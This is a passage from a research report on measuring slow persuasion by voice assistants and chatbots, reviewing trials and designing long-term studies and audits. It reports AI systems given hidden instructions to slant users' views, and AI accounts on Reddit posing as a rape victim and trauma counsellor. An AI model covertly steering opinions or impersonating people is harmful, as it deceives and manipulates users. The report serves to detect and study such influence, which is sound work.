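The result is a little over half of what the stealth chatbot achieved. If the assistant also makes a daily news comment on the issue, the listener hears about 34 leaning remarks in eight weeks, and the same calculation gives 0.12 SD. This assumes that the effect is proportional to the number of words and that the thirtieth remark works as well as the first, so 0.12 SD is probably too high. The comparison still suggests that how often the assistant raises a subject matters more than the fact that it speaks.

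### Public issues and brands over several weeks

Two smaller trials followed people's opinions through repeated, undisguised conversations. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) describes Talk2AI, in which 770 Italian adults had one conversation a week for four weeks. Each person talked to one of four models and kept the same topic throughout, either climate change, anxiety about maths or health misinformation. Each side sent ten messages per conversation.

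After every conversation, people rated the strength of their original arguments out of 100, how much the conversation had changed their views and how human it had felt. They also decided how much of an imaginary €100 to give to a relevant charity. Most people who began with strong convictions kept them. Large jumps were rare, and ratings typically changed by about 10 points from one week to the next. Ratings of opinion change varied more, and people who trusted language models more tended to report more change.

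Carrillo and colleagues conclude that repeated conversations change how people regard the AI, and how influenced they feel, more readily than they change people's convictions. That may be true, but the study can't establish it because it had no comparison group and took its first rating after the first conversation, so the baseline already included any immediate effect. In the early rounds, the website also offered ready-made replies such as "Are you sure about what you wrote?", which encouraged people to challenge the model. People can also move towards the other side while still thinking their original arguments were strong.

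The evidence for the title's claim about "susceptible" people is even weaker. It consists largely of people's own reports of having changed their minds, and participants in the spoken trial about feminism were poor judges of whether they had. People who trust AI may just be more willing to credit it with changing their minds.

In the other trial, Ischen, Araujo and colleagues (*Persuasion at First Sight?*, 2024) invited people in the Netherlands to get a recipe from a text assistant every weekday for three weeks. On days 5, 10 and 15, the assistant also recommended a lemonade from Belvoir, a brand the researchers chose because few participants would know it. The 242 people in the final analysis rated the brand from 1 to 7 after each recommendation.

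| Average rating | Day 5 | Day 10 | Day 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the brand | 4.55 | 4.76 | 4.91 |
| Likelihood of considering it | 4.04 | 4.07 | 4.30 |
| Trust in the assistant | 4.76 | 4.74 | 4.81 |

Attitudes to the brand rose by 0.36 points, or about 0.35 SD, which matches the effect of the overt conversation about UBI. Trust in the assistant hardly changed. People who trusted the assistant more than usual for them on day 10 liked the brand more on day 15, but trust on day 5 didn't predict attitudes to the brand on day 10. Trust also didn't predict later interest in buying the drink.

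Everyone got the same recommendations, so the trial had no control group and cannot show whether they gradually persuaded people. By the final survey, people had already answered questions about Belvoir twice, and a name can become more likeable just because it is familiar. The season might also have helped, since the assistant was recommending the drinks for spring and summer meals.

Ischen and colleagues may already have the data for a better comparison. To disguise the survey's purpose, they also asked about Fever Tree and Whole Earth, two drinks brands that the assistant never mentioned, but they used only the Belvoir scores in their analysis. If the other brands' ratings also rose, the questionnaire or the weather would be a more likely cause than the assistant.

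### Growing used to the assistant

The clearest changes over time are in how people regard the assistant itself. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The chatbot had a memory of earlier conversations for one group, a summary of a long questionnaire about the user for another, and no information about the user for a third.

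In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot each day and found it more competent and useful. They also became slightly more willing to follow its advice. By the end, they found it more acceptable for people to seek advice, care or friendship from chatbots, and especially to share intimate things with them.

Whether the chatbot remembered the user made surprisingly little difference to any of these results. After the first session, people with either kind of personalised chatbot were less willing to take its advice than people with the plain one, perhaps because it was unsettling that a chatbot they had just started using seemed to know them. The gap narrowed during the week. This is mildly reassuring about assistants such as Alexa+ that keep track of past conversations, although the trial lasted only five days and a family might use such an assistant for years.

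People in two of the groups also ended the week less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The exception was the group whose chatbot had the questionnaire summary. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this chatbot seemed more like a machine and so less like a substitute for a friend, but that is a guess they made after seeing the result.

Only one of these trials compared voice with text. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 people finished the trial (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly assigned participants to text chat, a neutral ChatGPT voice or a more expressive one, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

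| Version of ChatGPT | Average minutes per day |
|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 |
| Expressive voice | 6.16 |

Voice kept people talking for 28% to 42% longer than text did, which is one way a smart speaker could increase their exposure to persuasion. However, text users revealed more about themselves. Fang and colleagues think this may be because typing is more private. If so, people would presumably be even more guarded when speaking in a shared kitchen.

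Among people who used the chatbot for the same number of minutes, voice users were slightly less emotionally dependent on it than text users, by about 0.1 points on a five-point scale. This comparison leaves out any dependence that voice creates by keeping people talking longer. People who used the chatbot more each day were more dependent on it and lonelier, though they may have used it more because they were lonely. The advantages of voice shrank among the heaviest users and sometimes reversed with the neutral voice.

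The trial had no group without a chatbot, and its surveys didn't cover public issues. They did cover whom participants would choose to talk to about personal matters, and Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed those answers in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. Participants could pick both AI and a human. Over the 28 days, the share who would choose AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

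| Assigned topics | Would choose AI at the start | Would choose AI after 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

Using ChatGPT every day therefore didn't change whom people would confide in unless they could discuss their own lives with it. Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, this difference between groups is better evidence of cause than a rise over time would be. However, the groups already differed by 11 percentage points before they started, which chance would rarely produce in groups of about 330. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled are in the analysis, and uneven dropout may have made the groups less alike. Shi and colleagues adjusted for the starting answers, but that can't correct for every difference.

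They also ran two short experiments that are relevant to people who did not choose their assistant. Participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. The difference also appeared among people who had first preferred a human. Someone who dislikes the idea of a talking car may feel differently after a few useful conversations with one.

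### Whether convictions really move less

In these trials, attitudes to brands, feelings of closeness to an assistant and the preference for confiding in it all changed within weeks, while convictions about public issues hardly changed. This pattern would reassure people worried about elections, but the trials differ in so many ways that their designs may explain it.

| What changed | Exposure | Comparison group | Size of change |
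|---|---|---|---|
| Views on UBI | 1.2 hidden arguments per person | Randomised | 0.034 SD |
| Views on social media | Paid discussion with a slanted chatbot | Randomised | 0.17 SD |
| Views on UBI | One overt conversation | Randomised | 0.36 SD |
| Conviction in Talk2AI | Four weekly conversations | None | Little movement |
| Liking for Belvoir | Two further recommendations | None | 0.35 SD |
| Preference for AI on personal matters | 28 days of personal rather than impersonal topics | Randomised | About 0.35 SD |

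The last figure is the difference between the personal and impersonal groups, converted into standard deviations by assuming that willingness to choose AI follows a bell curve.

The UBI rows are the best evidence against the rule. Within a single experiment, people who had an open conversation about UBI changed their views ten times as much as people assigned to weeks of hidden remarks about it. An assistant that spends time on a public issue can clearly change people's views on it, at least for a while. Everyone heard the lemonade recommendation, which was about nothing else, while most people assigned to the hidden remarks heard one argument about UBI or none.

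The case for the rule is even weaker without the results that have no comparison group. Those are the lemonade figure, Talk2AI and the daily rise in closeness to the DeepMind chatbot. Every group in the DeepMind trial had the same five sessions, and the part that the researchers did randomise mostly made no difference. The only remaining support is the preference for confiding in AI, which shifted about as much after up to 28 conversations as views on UBI did after one overt conversation.

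The one fair comparison within a single trial comes from the eight-week experiment, where the hidden instruction changed people's opinion of the platform by 0.11 to 0.13 SD and their opinion of UBI by 0.034 SD. Views of the assistant seemed to change more than views of UBI, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. This makes sense because people had evidence about the assistant every time they used it and heard about UBI perhaps twice.

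Repeated use seems to reliably teach people something about the assistant, and to affect their other attitudes to the extent that the assistant dwells on those subjects. Opinions about an unfamiliar lemonade are probably easier to change than opinions about abortion, but it is still unknown whether brands are easier than policies in general, because no trial has given people equal numbers of remarks about both.

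Growing attachment to an assistant could contribute to slow persuasion even if it changes no beliefs at first. Someone who comes to prefer the assistant for personal questions may ask it more of them, including some that touch on money, schools or crime, and so get more answers from it without the company doing anything. A hidden slant could counteract this by making the assistant less appealing, as it did slightly in the UBI experiment. But the participants who felt that something was off kept chatting, at least while the researchers were paying them $4 a week.

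## Designing a trial that could detect slow change

The eight-week experiment on universal basic income (UBI) estimated an effect of 0.034 SD, but a trial of its size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 SD or more, so it could easily have missed this one. A trial of slow change would have to detect an effect just as small, over a much longer period and in homes where several people share one speaker. Whether it can do so depends mostly on choices researchers make before participants hear any of the assistant's remarks.

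### What the control group hears

The simplest control group uses the ordinary assistant, as in the UBI experiment. The treated group then hears more about the issue than the control group does, and what it hears favours one side. A regulator worried about what a company might do may well want to measure the combined effect. To isolate the effect of favouring one side, researchers can have the control group's assistant raise the issue as often but present both sides. Velez and colleagues did something similar in their side test on social media.

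Another option is for the assistant to favour one side in half of the homes and the opposite side in the rest. If each version moves people 0.02 SD towards its side, the two groups end up 0.04 SD apart. That is twice the difference expected between one version and a balanced assistant, so the trial needs only a quarter as many people, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. This comparison can't show whether only one side's remarks changed people's views, so a small group with a balanced assistant is also worth keeping. The design also suits a shared speaker, because the side the assistant favours doesn't depend on the listener's views. In the UBI experiment, the chatbot argued against each participant's own view, which a kitchen speaker can't do for a couple who disagree.

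### Randomising people, homes, cars or restaurants

Velez and colleagues could randomise individuals because each person had their own account, but a smart speaker answers everyone within earshot. If researchers assign a husband to slanted remarks and his wife to ordinary ones, she will hear some of his. If the wives in a trial hear half of the slanted remarks, the difference between them and their husbands is halved, and detecting it takes four times as many people.

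It is safer to randomise people who share a voice assistant as a group. At home, the group is the household, including the car if the same account runs the assistant there. For taxis and company cars, it is everyone who uses the vehicle. For restaurant headsets, it is the whole restaurant, because the crew work and talk together.

Chance can still make the groups unequal, particularly when there are few of them. Velez and colleagues reduced this risk by sorting participants into 158 blocks of 20 people with similar views on UBI, platform use and trust, and then randomising within each block. Researchers could sort households the same way, by their average view and how much they use the speaker.

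### Which attitudes to measure, and when

Answers to a single survey question vary from week to week even when people's views don't, and averaging the answers to several questions removes much of this noise. *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) describes a canvassing experiment on abortion in which the average correlation between answers before and after the canvassing was 0.5 for single questions and 0.9 for an index of several.

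The survey should also ask what people believe experts think, since those beliefs showed the longest-lasting change in the social media test. It should include an issue that the assistant never mentions, partly to disguise the survey's purpose. If attitudes to that issue also differ between the groups, the assistant's remarks are probably not the cause.

*Talk2AI* (2026), which describes the data from the four-week Italian trial, criticises researchers for often treating attitude change as a single end-point. A trial of slow change needs enough surveys to trace how attitudes change over time. The surveys should be close together at the start and just after the slanted remarks stop, when attitudes are likely to move fastest, and can be months apart in between.

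### How many people the trial needs

The sample size depends on the smallest effect worth finding. Akbulut and colleagues chose 0.30 SD for their five-day trial, ran 5,000 simulations and set a target of 380 people per group. A trial of slow persuasion should be able to detect a much smaller effect, because a shift of 0.02 SD would change about 0.8% of votes in an evenly split electorate, which could decide a close election.

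The minimum detectable effect depends on the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one sample to another:

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error

The two numbers in brackets set a 5% false-alarm risk and an 80% chance of detection, as in the audit calculation. The UBI experiment had 2,566 people and a standard error of 0.018 SD, so its minimum detectable effect was 2.8 × 0.018, or about 0.05 SD.

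To detect 0.02 SD, the standard error has to fall to 0.02 ÷ 2.8, or 0.00714. It shrinks with the square root of the number of people:

people needed = 2,566 × (0.018 ÷ 0.00714)² ≈ 16,300

If researchers randomise households, they need more people, because a second person from the same home adds less new information than a stranger would. The adjustment is:

multiplier = 1 + (people per group − 1) × correlation within the group

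With 2.5 people per household and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 1.45, which raises the total to about 23,600 people. The table uses the same formula for cars and restaurants, also with assumed correlations.

| Unit randomised | People per unit | Correlation | People needed | Units needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | | 16,300 | 16,300 |
| Shared car | 2 | 0.3 | 21,200 | 10,600 |
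| Household | 2.5 | 0.3 | 23,600 | 9,450 |
| Restaurant crew | 20 | 0.1 | 47,300 | 2,360 |

These are people who answer the final survey. If 81% do, as in the UBI experiment, a household trial has to enrol about 29,100.

The correlation that matters is between the parts of people's answers that their earlier answers don't predict. A couple who have always agreed about taxes may have highly correlated opinions but much less correlated changes in opinion, so 0.3 may be too cautious.

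### What earlier surveys save

Without surveys before the treatment, even the 16,300 would be far too few. For two equal groups, the framework that Broockman and colleagues developed implies:

standard error = 2 × √(1 − R²) ÷ √(number of people)

R² is the share of the variation in final answers that earlier answers predict. Without earlier answers, a trial of 2,566 people would have a standard error of about 0.04. Velez and colleagues had six earlier measures of each person's view of UBI, and their standard error was 0.018. That implies an R² of about 0.79 if the index has a standard deviation of about 1.

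| Measured before treatment | R² | People needed to detect 0.02 SD |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 78,400 |
| One question | 0.25 | 58,800 |
| Six measures, as in the UBI experiment | 0.79 | 16,300 |
| Index in the canvassing experiment | 0.81 | 14,900 |

Adjusting for answers to a single earlier question reduces the required sample by only a quarter, while adjusting for a good index of several questions reduces it by about four fifths. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Design* explains that the treatment must not affect these measures, so researchers should ideally collect them before it starts.

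The savings will be smaller in a long trial. People change their minds for many reasons over a year, so their earlier answers predict the final ones less well. If R² fell to 0.6, the trial would need about 31,400 people instead of 16,300, before any adjustment for households.

### Telling accumulation from a one-off shift

Suppose the treated group differs from the control group by 0.06 SD after eight weeks. The difference may have built up over many remarks, or one memorable remark in the first week may have caused all of it. A single survey can't show which happened.

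With several surveys, researchers can compare slopes, or how fast attitudes change in each group. The gap between the groups grows if the effects of remarks accumulate, but stays flat or shrinks after a one-off shift. Under the accumulation model, the gap also levels off after two or three months if each remark's effect fades completely, so the later slope is more informative. In the worked example, the gap grows from 0.08 SD at three months to 0.14 SD at twelve if a tenth of each effect never fades, but stays at about 0.07 SD if everything fades.

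Measuring how much a gap has grown takes more people than measuring the gap once, because both surveys contain error. If the errors are independent, the smallest growth that a trial the size of the UBI experiment could detect is about 0.07 SD (2.8 × 0.018 × √2), slightly more than the 0.06 SD predicted in the worked example.

Researchers can also vary the dose at random. In the worked example, a listener hears 36 leaning remarks a year, or 219 if the assistant makes a daily news comment. If every remark has the same effect, the larger dose has about six times the effect. If each doubling of the number of remarks adds the same amount, the larger dose has only about 1.5 times the effect. If people respond only to the first remark they hear, both doses have about the same effect.

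### Following people after the remarks stop

The best way to estimate the share of the effect that never fades is to return the assistant to normal and keep surveying people. The table shows the worked example's predictions for a short and a long trial, assuming 0.7 remarks a week and an effect of 0.02 SD per remark.

| When researchers measure the gap | Everything fades (SD) | A tenth never fades (SD) |
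|---|---|---|
| After 8 weeks of remarks | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Six months after those 8 weeks | 0.000 | 0.011 |
| After a year of remarks | 0.074 | 0.139 |
| Six months after that year | 0.000 | 0.073 |

After eight weeks, the two cases differ by only 0.005 SD. Detecting that difference would take about 240,000 people, even if researchers knew every other number in the model exactly. Six months later the difference is still only 0.011 SD, because eight weeks of remarks have little lasting effect. After a year of remarks, the lasting effect is large enough for a trial of a few thousand people to detect.

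The calculation needs care, because 0.073 is about half of 0.139, but the lasting share is a tenth. By the end of the year, most of the temporary effect of the earlier remarks has already gone. With 19% fading each week, the temporary part at any moment equals about 5.3 weeks of new remarks (1 ÷ 0.19). The lasting part contains all 52 weeks. Researchers can therefore convert both to weekly amounts:

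lasting part: 0.073 ÷ 52 = 0.0014 SD per week

temporary part: (0.139 − 0.073) ÷ 5.3 = 0.0125 SD per week

The lasting part is about a tenth of the total. The 19% is an assumption unless the trial estimates it by surveying participants in the first two months after the remarks stop.

Even a six-month follow-up may not distinguish a permanent effect from one that fades over years. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) followed people for only 14 to 16 days and acknowledges that this can't show whether effects persist, strengthen or fade over months or years.

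### How a trial can go wrong

People who dislike what the assistant says may leave the trial, which makes the assistant look more persuasive than it is. Suppose 80% of the control group answer the final survey but only 75% of the treated group do. If the extra 5% who left are on average 0.5 SD further from the assistant's side than the 75% who stayed, the remaining treated group will appear to have moved 0.031 SD towards that side even if nobody changed their mind. That is nearly as large as the effect in the UBI experiment.

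Researchers can look for this problem by comparing the groups' response rates and the earlier attitudes of those who remain. In the UBI experiment, 81% of each group answered, and respondents were similar across groups. In the contest between AI and human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found similar return rates at the long follow-up. The AI's advantage held under both reweighting, which gives more weight to people who resemble those who left, and bounding, which recalculates the result under pessimistic assumptions about those who left.

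Someone who answers six survey questions about rent control every month may also start to notice what the assistant says about it. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, says few researchers use repeated measurement in survey experiments because they fear it will change the results. As its title suggests, the paper considers this fear overdone. But a survey experiment may last only a few minutes, and a year of surveys gives people many more chances to guess the purpose. Researchers can test for this by randomly giving some households fewer surveys. If the assistant has a different effect on those households, the surveys are interfering.

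When a trial randomises households, conversation within the home becomes part of the household's effect, but arguments can still spread between households. A participant may hear a friend's speaker, or repeat an argument at work to someone in the control group. At the end of the trial, researchers can ask people where else they heard the arguments. If many in the control group name another participant, the trial has probably underestimated the effect.

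A trial needs many more survey responses if the treatment reaches few of the people assigned to it. Broockman and colleagues give the example of canvassers who change the votes of 5% of the people they speak to. If the canvassers reach everyone they are assigned to, the trial needs about 3,200 survey responses. If they reach only 20%, the average effect falls to 1 percentage point and the trial needs about 80,000. In the UBI experiment, the chatbot raised the subject with far fewer people than Velez and colleagues had expected. Researchers could catch such a shortfall early by checking the logs after the first month.

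A control group that hears balanced remarks can reduce the cost of the trial. Canvassing researchers sometimes have canvassers talk to the control group about an unrelated subject, such as recycling, to find out who opens the door. They can then compare only the people reached in each group. Researchers could similarly use an assistant's logs to identify who heard a remark on the subject, whether balanced or slanted. The comparison is fair only if the slant doesn't affect who goes on to hear a remark.

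Product updates are hard to avoid in a year-long trial. Velez and colleagues added economics features midway and gave them to every group, so the comparison between groups remained fair. But the treated group heard about universal basic income much more often after the update, so a larger effect in the last three weeks could have come from more frequent exposure instead of gradual accumulation. Researchers should keep one version of the model for the whole trial if possible, and otherwise audit its answers every month.

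The last problem is testing too many outcomes. If researchers test 20 unrelated attitudes at the usual 5% significance threshold and the assistant affects none of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have changed. Before the UBI experiment began, the groups differed on one of 20 characteristics, how often people used AI, which is about what chance would produce. Researchers should name one main outcome before they see any results and use a stricter threshold for the rest. With a simple correction for 20 tests, a trial would need about 1.9 times as many people to detect the same effect.

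### Consent when people can't know everything

Telling people exactly which remarks to watch for would change how they listen, but a trial can still ask for their consent. Velez and colleagues told participants that they might encounter persuasive information. The consent form in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of AI with hidden incentives, said "we will not describe all study details up front", and participants got a full explanation afterwards. The consent form in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) warned that information might be inaccurate, and everyone the AI had tried to convince of a conspiracy received corrections before leaving.

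Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions, without asking for their consent. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the AI comments and found that 43% included a claim to a personal identity or experience. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

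The researchers also had another AI guess users' age, ethnicity and politics from their old posts. They falsely told it that the users had consented, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* adds that the researchers switched from values-based arguments to personalised ones without seeking new approval.

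The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment ended, and the moderators told users in April 2025. The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The university at first declined to block publication, calling the risks minimal and the insights important. It gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and Reddit threatened legal action. The researchers then apologised, withheld the results and permanently stopped using the data, as Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports.

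People bore the risks of an experiment that never produced a published result. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum was happy to help researchers who asked first, and pointed to a list of earlier studies the forum had taken part in.

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says researchers may do without prior consent only if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is valuable enough to justify it. They must then explain the study as soon as possible and let people withdraw their data. They also need permission from whoever is responsible for the community, such as a school's administration. Hurst thinks the Zurich study probably wouldn't have qualified as low-risk because of its fake trauma therapist.

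A home trial doesn't need that exception, because researchers can ask every adult in the household for consent beforehand. One account holder's agreement isn't enough, since the others will hear the remarks too. A restaurant trial would need the employer's permission, but researchers should also get the workers' own consent, and workers may find it hard to refuse.

Debriefing, the explanation participants get afterwards, is a harder problem. Researchers who want to know how much of the effect remains after six months can't reveal the assistant's lean when exposure ends, because people might then correct their views. This delay conflicts with Hurst's rule to explain as soon as possible. A reasonable compromise is to choose a low-stakes issue, tell people at the start when the full explanation will come, and let them leave and receive it at any time.

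Debriefing may not undo the persuasion either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), AI models steered people towards randomly chosen "sponsored" books. Between 30% and 39% of participants in each group initially kept their chosen book instead of taking $1. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, that share fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups where the AI had tried to persuade people. Many may have liked the book, but the result is a reason to check attitudes again after a debriefing.

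Letting people delete their data, as Akbulut and colleagues did, can also make dropout unequal between groups, because people who resent the assistant's slant are more likely to request deletion. Researchers should still honour those requests and report how many came from each group.

### A one-year trial in 6,000 homes

A trial of a home assistant could use the question of whether to stop changing the clocks twice a year. Both sides have reasonable arguments, the assistant could mention these naturally when people set alarms, and a small change of opinion would do little harm.

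The researchers enrol 6,000 households with two adults and no children, and both adults consent. In every home, the assistant makes an average of 4.2 short, true remarks a week about the clocks. The groups differ only in how many of these remarks favour one side, and the rest are balanced.

| Group | Households | Leaning remarks per week | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 3,000 | 4.2 | Half for the change, half against |
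| Occasional | 2,000 | 0.7 | Half for the change, half against |
| Balanced | 1,000 | 0 | None |

Everyone answers three surveys in the month before the remarks start. Six more follow after 1, 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. The assistant then returns to normal, and the last three surveys come one, two and six months later. To check whether the surveys alert people, a random quarter of households skip those between the start and month 12. After the final survey, participants learn which remarks their assistant made, read the best arguments for the other side and can delete their data.

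Paying 12,000 adults $10 per survey would cost at most $1.44 million. Recruitment is harder, because enrolling that many at the sign-up rate in the UBI experiment would take about 13.5 million invitations. A speaker company would probably have to invite its own customers.

If 70% of adults answer at month 12, the frequent group has 4,200 responses. With an R² of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.3 between partners, the standard error of the gap between homes that heard opposite sides is:

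√(4 × 0.4 × 1.3 ÷ 4,200) ≈ 0.022 SD

If both sides are equally persuasive, the effect of one side's remarks is half that gap, so its standard error is 0.011 SD. The minimum detectable effect is about 0.03 SD, and almost the same at month 18 if 65% of participants still answer. In the occasional group it is about 0.04 SD at month 12. The table shows the accumulation model's predictions for each side.

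| Effect per remark (SD) | Share that never fades | Occasional, month 12 | Frequent, month 12 | Frequent, month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | None | 0.007 | 0.044 | 0.000 |
| 0.002 | A tenth | 0.014 | 0.084 | 0.044 |
| 0.02 | None | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| 0.02 | A tenth | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.44 |

If each remark has an effect of 0.002 SD, the trial would probably detect nothing in the occasional group but should detect an effect in the frequent group at month 12. If a tenth of the effect lasts, it should still be detectable at month 18, six months after the remarks stop. At 0.001 SD per remark, if a tenth of the effect lasts, the trial would probably still detect it at month 12 but could easily miss what remains at month 18.

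An estimate of exactly zero at month 12 would also be useful, because its 95% confidence interval would extend only about 0.02 SD in either direction. At this dose, that would make an effect of 0.002 SD per remark hard to defend, even one that fades completely.

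## Detecting change after an assistant is on the market

Most assistants reach homes and cars without a year-long trial, so researchers have to look for change among people who already use them. A company can keep a randomly chosen group of users, called a holdback group, on the old version. It can also send an update to some customers months before others and compare the two groups in the meantime. Outside researchers can survey a panel of users who agree to share their usage logs. Anyone can also test an assistant on simulated listeners, which are computer models of how people change their minds.

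| Method | What it can catch | Who can run it | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdback group | The long-run effect of a new version compared with the old one | The company | Both versions may lean the same way |
| Staggered rollout | Change in the months after an update | The company, or outsiders who know which customers got it first | Early and late customers may already be changing differently |
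| Linked panel | Whether people who hear more leaning remarks change more | Outsiders, if users consent | People who hear more differ in other ways |
| Simulated listeners | Large differences between versions, even before release | Anyone with access to the assistant | The simulation may not behave as people do over time |

### Keeping some users on the old version

A holdback group is the closest of these methods to a proper trial, because who gets the new version is random. A speaker company could keep a random sample of households on the old version for a year and ask both groups the same questions about public issues and brands.

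The size of the holdback group limits what the company can detect. Suppose 5,000 people in that group and 35,000 people with the new version answer the surveys. With the precision of the experiment on universal basic income (UBI), the smallest difference the company could reliably detect is about 0.019 SD. If the same 40,000 people were split equally, the smallest detectable difference would be 0.013 SD. Surveying millions more people on the new version would lower the first figure only to 0.018 SD.

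That is enough to catch some plausible changes. If an update raises the share of answers that lean to one side in the worked example from 50% to 60%, the listener hears about seven more of them a year. If each remark has an effect of 0.02 SD and a tenth of that effect never fades, the groups would be about 0.03 SD apart after a year. With an effect of 0.002 SD per remark, the gap would be 0.003 SD, which is too small for the company to detect.

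Comparing users of a new version with a holdback group kept on the old one measures only the difference between the two versions. If both favour the same side equally, surveys will show no difference, however far people's views have moved. The new version also gives better directions or recipes, so a difference in attitudes may not come from slanted remarks. Companies retire old versions, as Google is doing with its older assistant, and people kept on a deteriorating product may leave or grow annoyed with the company. The company also decides whether anyone else sees the results.

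### A rollout to 40,000 car owners

A staggered rollout avoids some of these problems, because everyone gets the new assistant eventually. Suppose a carmaker installs it in half of its cars in January and the rest in April. Just before each update, the carmaker surveys 40,000 owners, half from each group, about their support for a congestion charge on a scale from 0 to 100. The results below are invented.

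| Average support | January | April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early cars | 50.0 | 51.2 | +1.2 |
| Late cars | 50.6 | 51.3 | +0.7 |

The April scores alone suggest that the assistant lowered support slightly, but the early group started 0.6 points behind. The early group's rise of 1.2 points is misleading too, because support also rose among owners who didn't have the assistant yet, perhaps because of something in the news. A difference-in-differences estimate deals with both problems by subtracting the late group's change from the early group's:

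(51.2 − 50.0) − (51.3 − 50.6) = 0.5 points

If opinions have a spread of 27 points, that is about 0.019 SD. Scaling up the precision of the UBI experiment gives the smallest effect this survey could reliably detect:

2.8 × 0.018 × √(2,566 ÷ 40,000) ≈ 0.013 SD

The half-point effect is therefore large enough to detect, but only with good measurement. Velez and colleagues had six earlier measures of each person's view. If the carmaker asks a single question once before and once after, and the answers correlate at 0.5, the detection limit rises to about 0.028 SD.

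The order in which individual cars are updated also has to be close to random. Companies often find it easier to update a whole model or region at once, and owners in the same batch get the same local news and have similar incomes. With 40 batches of 1,000 owners, a correlation of only 0.005 between changes of opinion within a batch raises the smallest detectable effect to about 0.031 SD.

If the old assistant had no lean and a tenth of each effect never fades, the accumulation model in the worked example predicts a gap of 0.08 SD after three months when each remark has an effect of 0.02 SD. The survey would easily detect that. If each remark has an effect of 0.002 SD, the gap is 0.008 SD, which the survey would probably miss. A daily news comment on the issue would raise this smaller gap to about 0.05 SD, which the survey would probably detect.

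The surveys remain useful after April, when everyone has the assistant. If each remark's effect fades completely, the late group soon catches up. If a tenth never fades, the early group keeps that part of the extra 13 weeks of remarks:

0.1 × 0.7 × 0.02 × 13 ≈ 0.018 SD

A carmaker could learn whether part of the effect lasts by surveying both groups again a year later, without denying anyone the new product. To get the same precision, it would need about half of the 40,000 owners to keep answering.

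### How earlier trends expose a bad comparison

The difference-in-differences estimate assumes that both groups' views would have changed by the same amount without the assistant. Nobody can observe that directly, but older surveys can show whether the groups' views had been changing at the same rate. The table shows two possible histories that both produce an estimate of 0.5 points.

| Survey | Early minus late, good comparison | Early minus late, bad comparison |
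|---|---|---|
| Six months before the update | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| Three months before | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| Just before | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Three months after | −0.1 | −0.1 |

In the good comparison, the gap barely moves until the early cars get the assistant, while in the bad one it was already shrinking by half a point every three months. Running the calculation for the bad comparison on the three months before the update gives an "effect" of 0.5 points before anyone had the assistant. The carmaker may have updated its newest and most expensive cars first, and their owners may have been becoming more favorable to the congestion charge for other reasons.

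Google's Gemini reached Android Auto about five months before it reached cars with Google built-in. A study comparing the two groups of users would be open to this objection, because people who connect a phone to an ordinary car may differ in age, income and politics from people who buy a car with Google's software in it.

In a survey of this size, the check could miss a difference in earlier trends smaller than about 0.35 points. Two groups that had always moved together can also diverge in the month of the update for another reason, such as a vote on congestion charging in a city with many early cars. Some owners postpone updates, and the carmaker should classify them by the date it offered the assistant, since people who install it quickly probably differ from people who put it off.

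### Panels that share their logs

Holdback groups and rollouts can show whether attitudes changed, but surveys alone can't show what people heard. In the UBI experiment, researchers found from the logs that the chatbot had never raised the subject with 40% of the treated group. Without the logs, they couldn't have told whether few people had received the message or many had ignored it. Velez and colleagues recommend that future assessments measure how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use. Researchers could do this by recruiting a panel, surveying its members every few months and asking them to donate their logs. The panel could include owners of several companies' products, which no single company could easily arrange.

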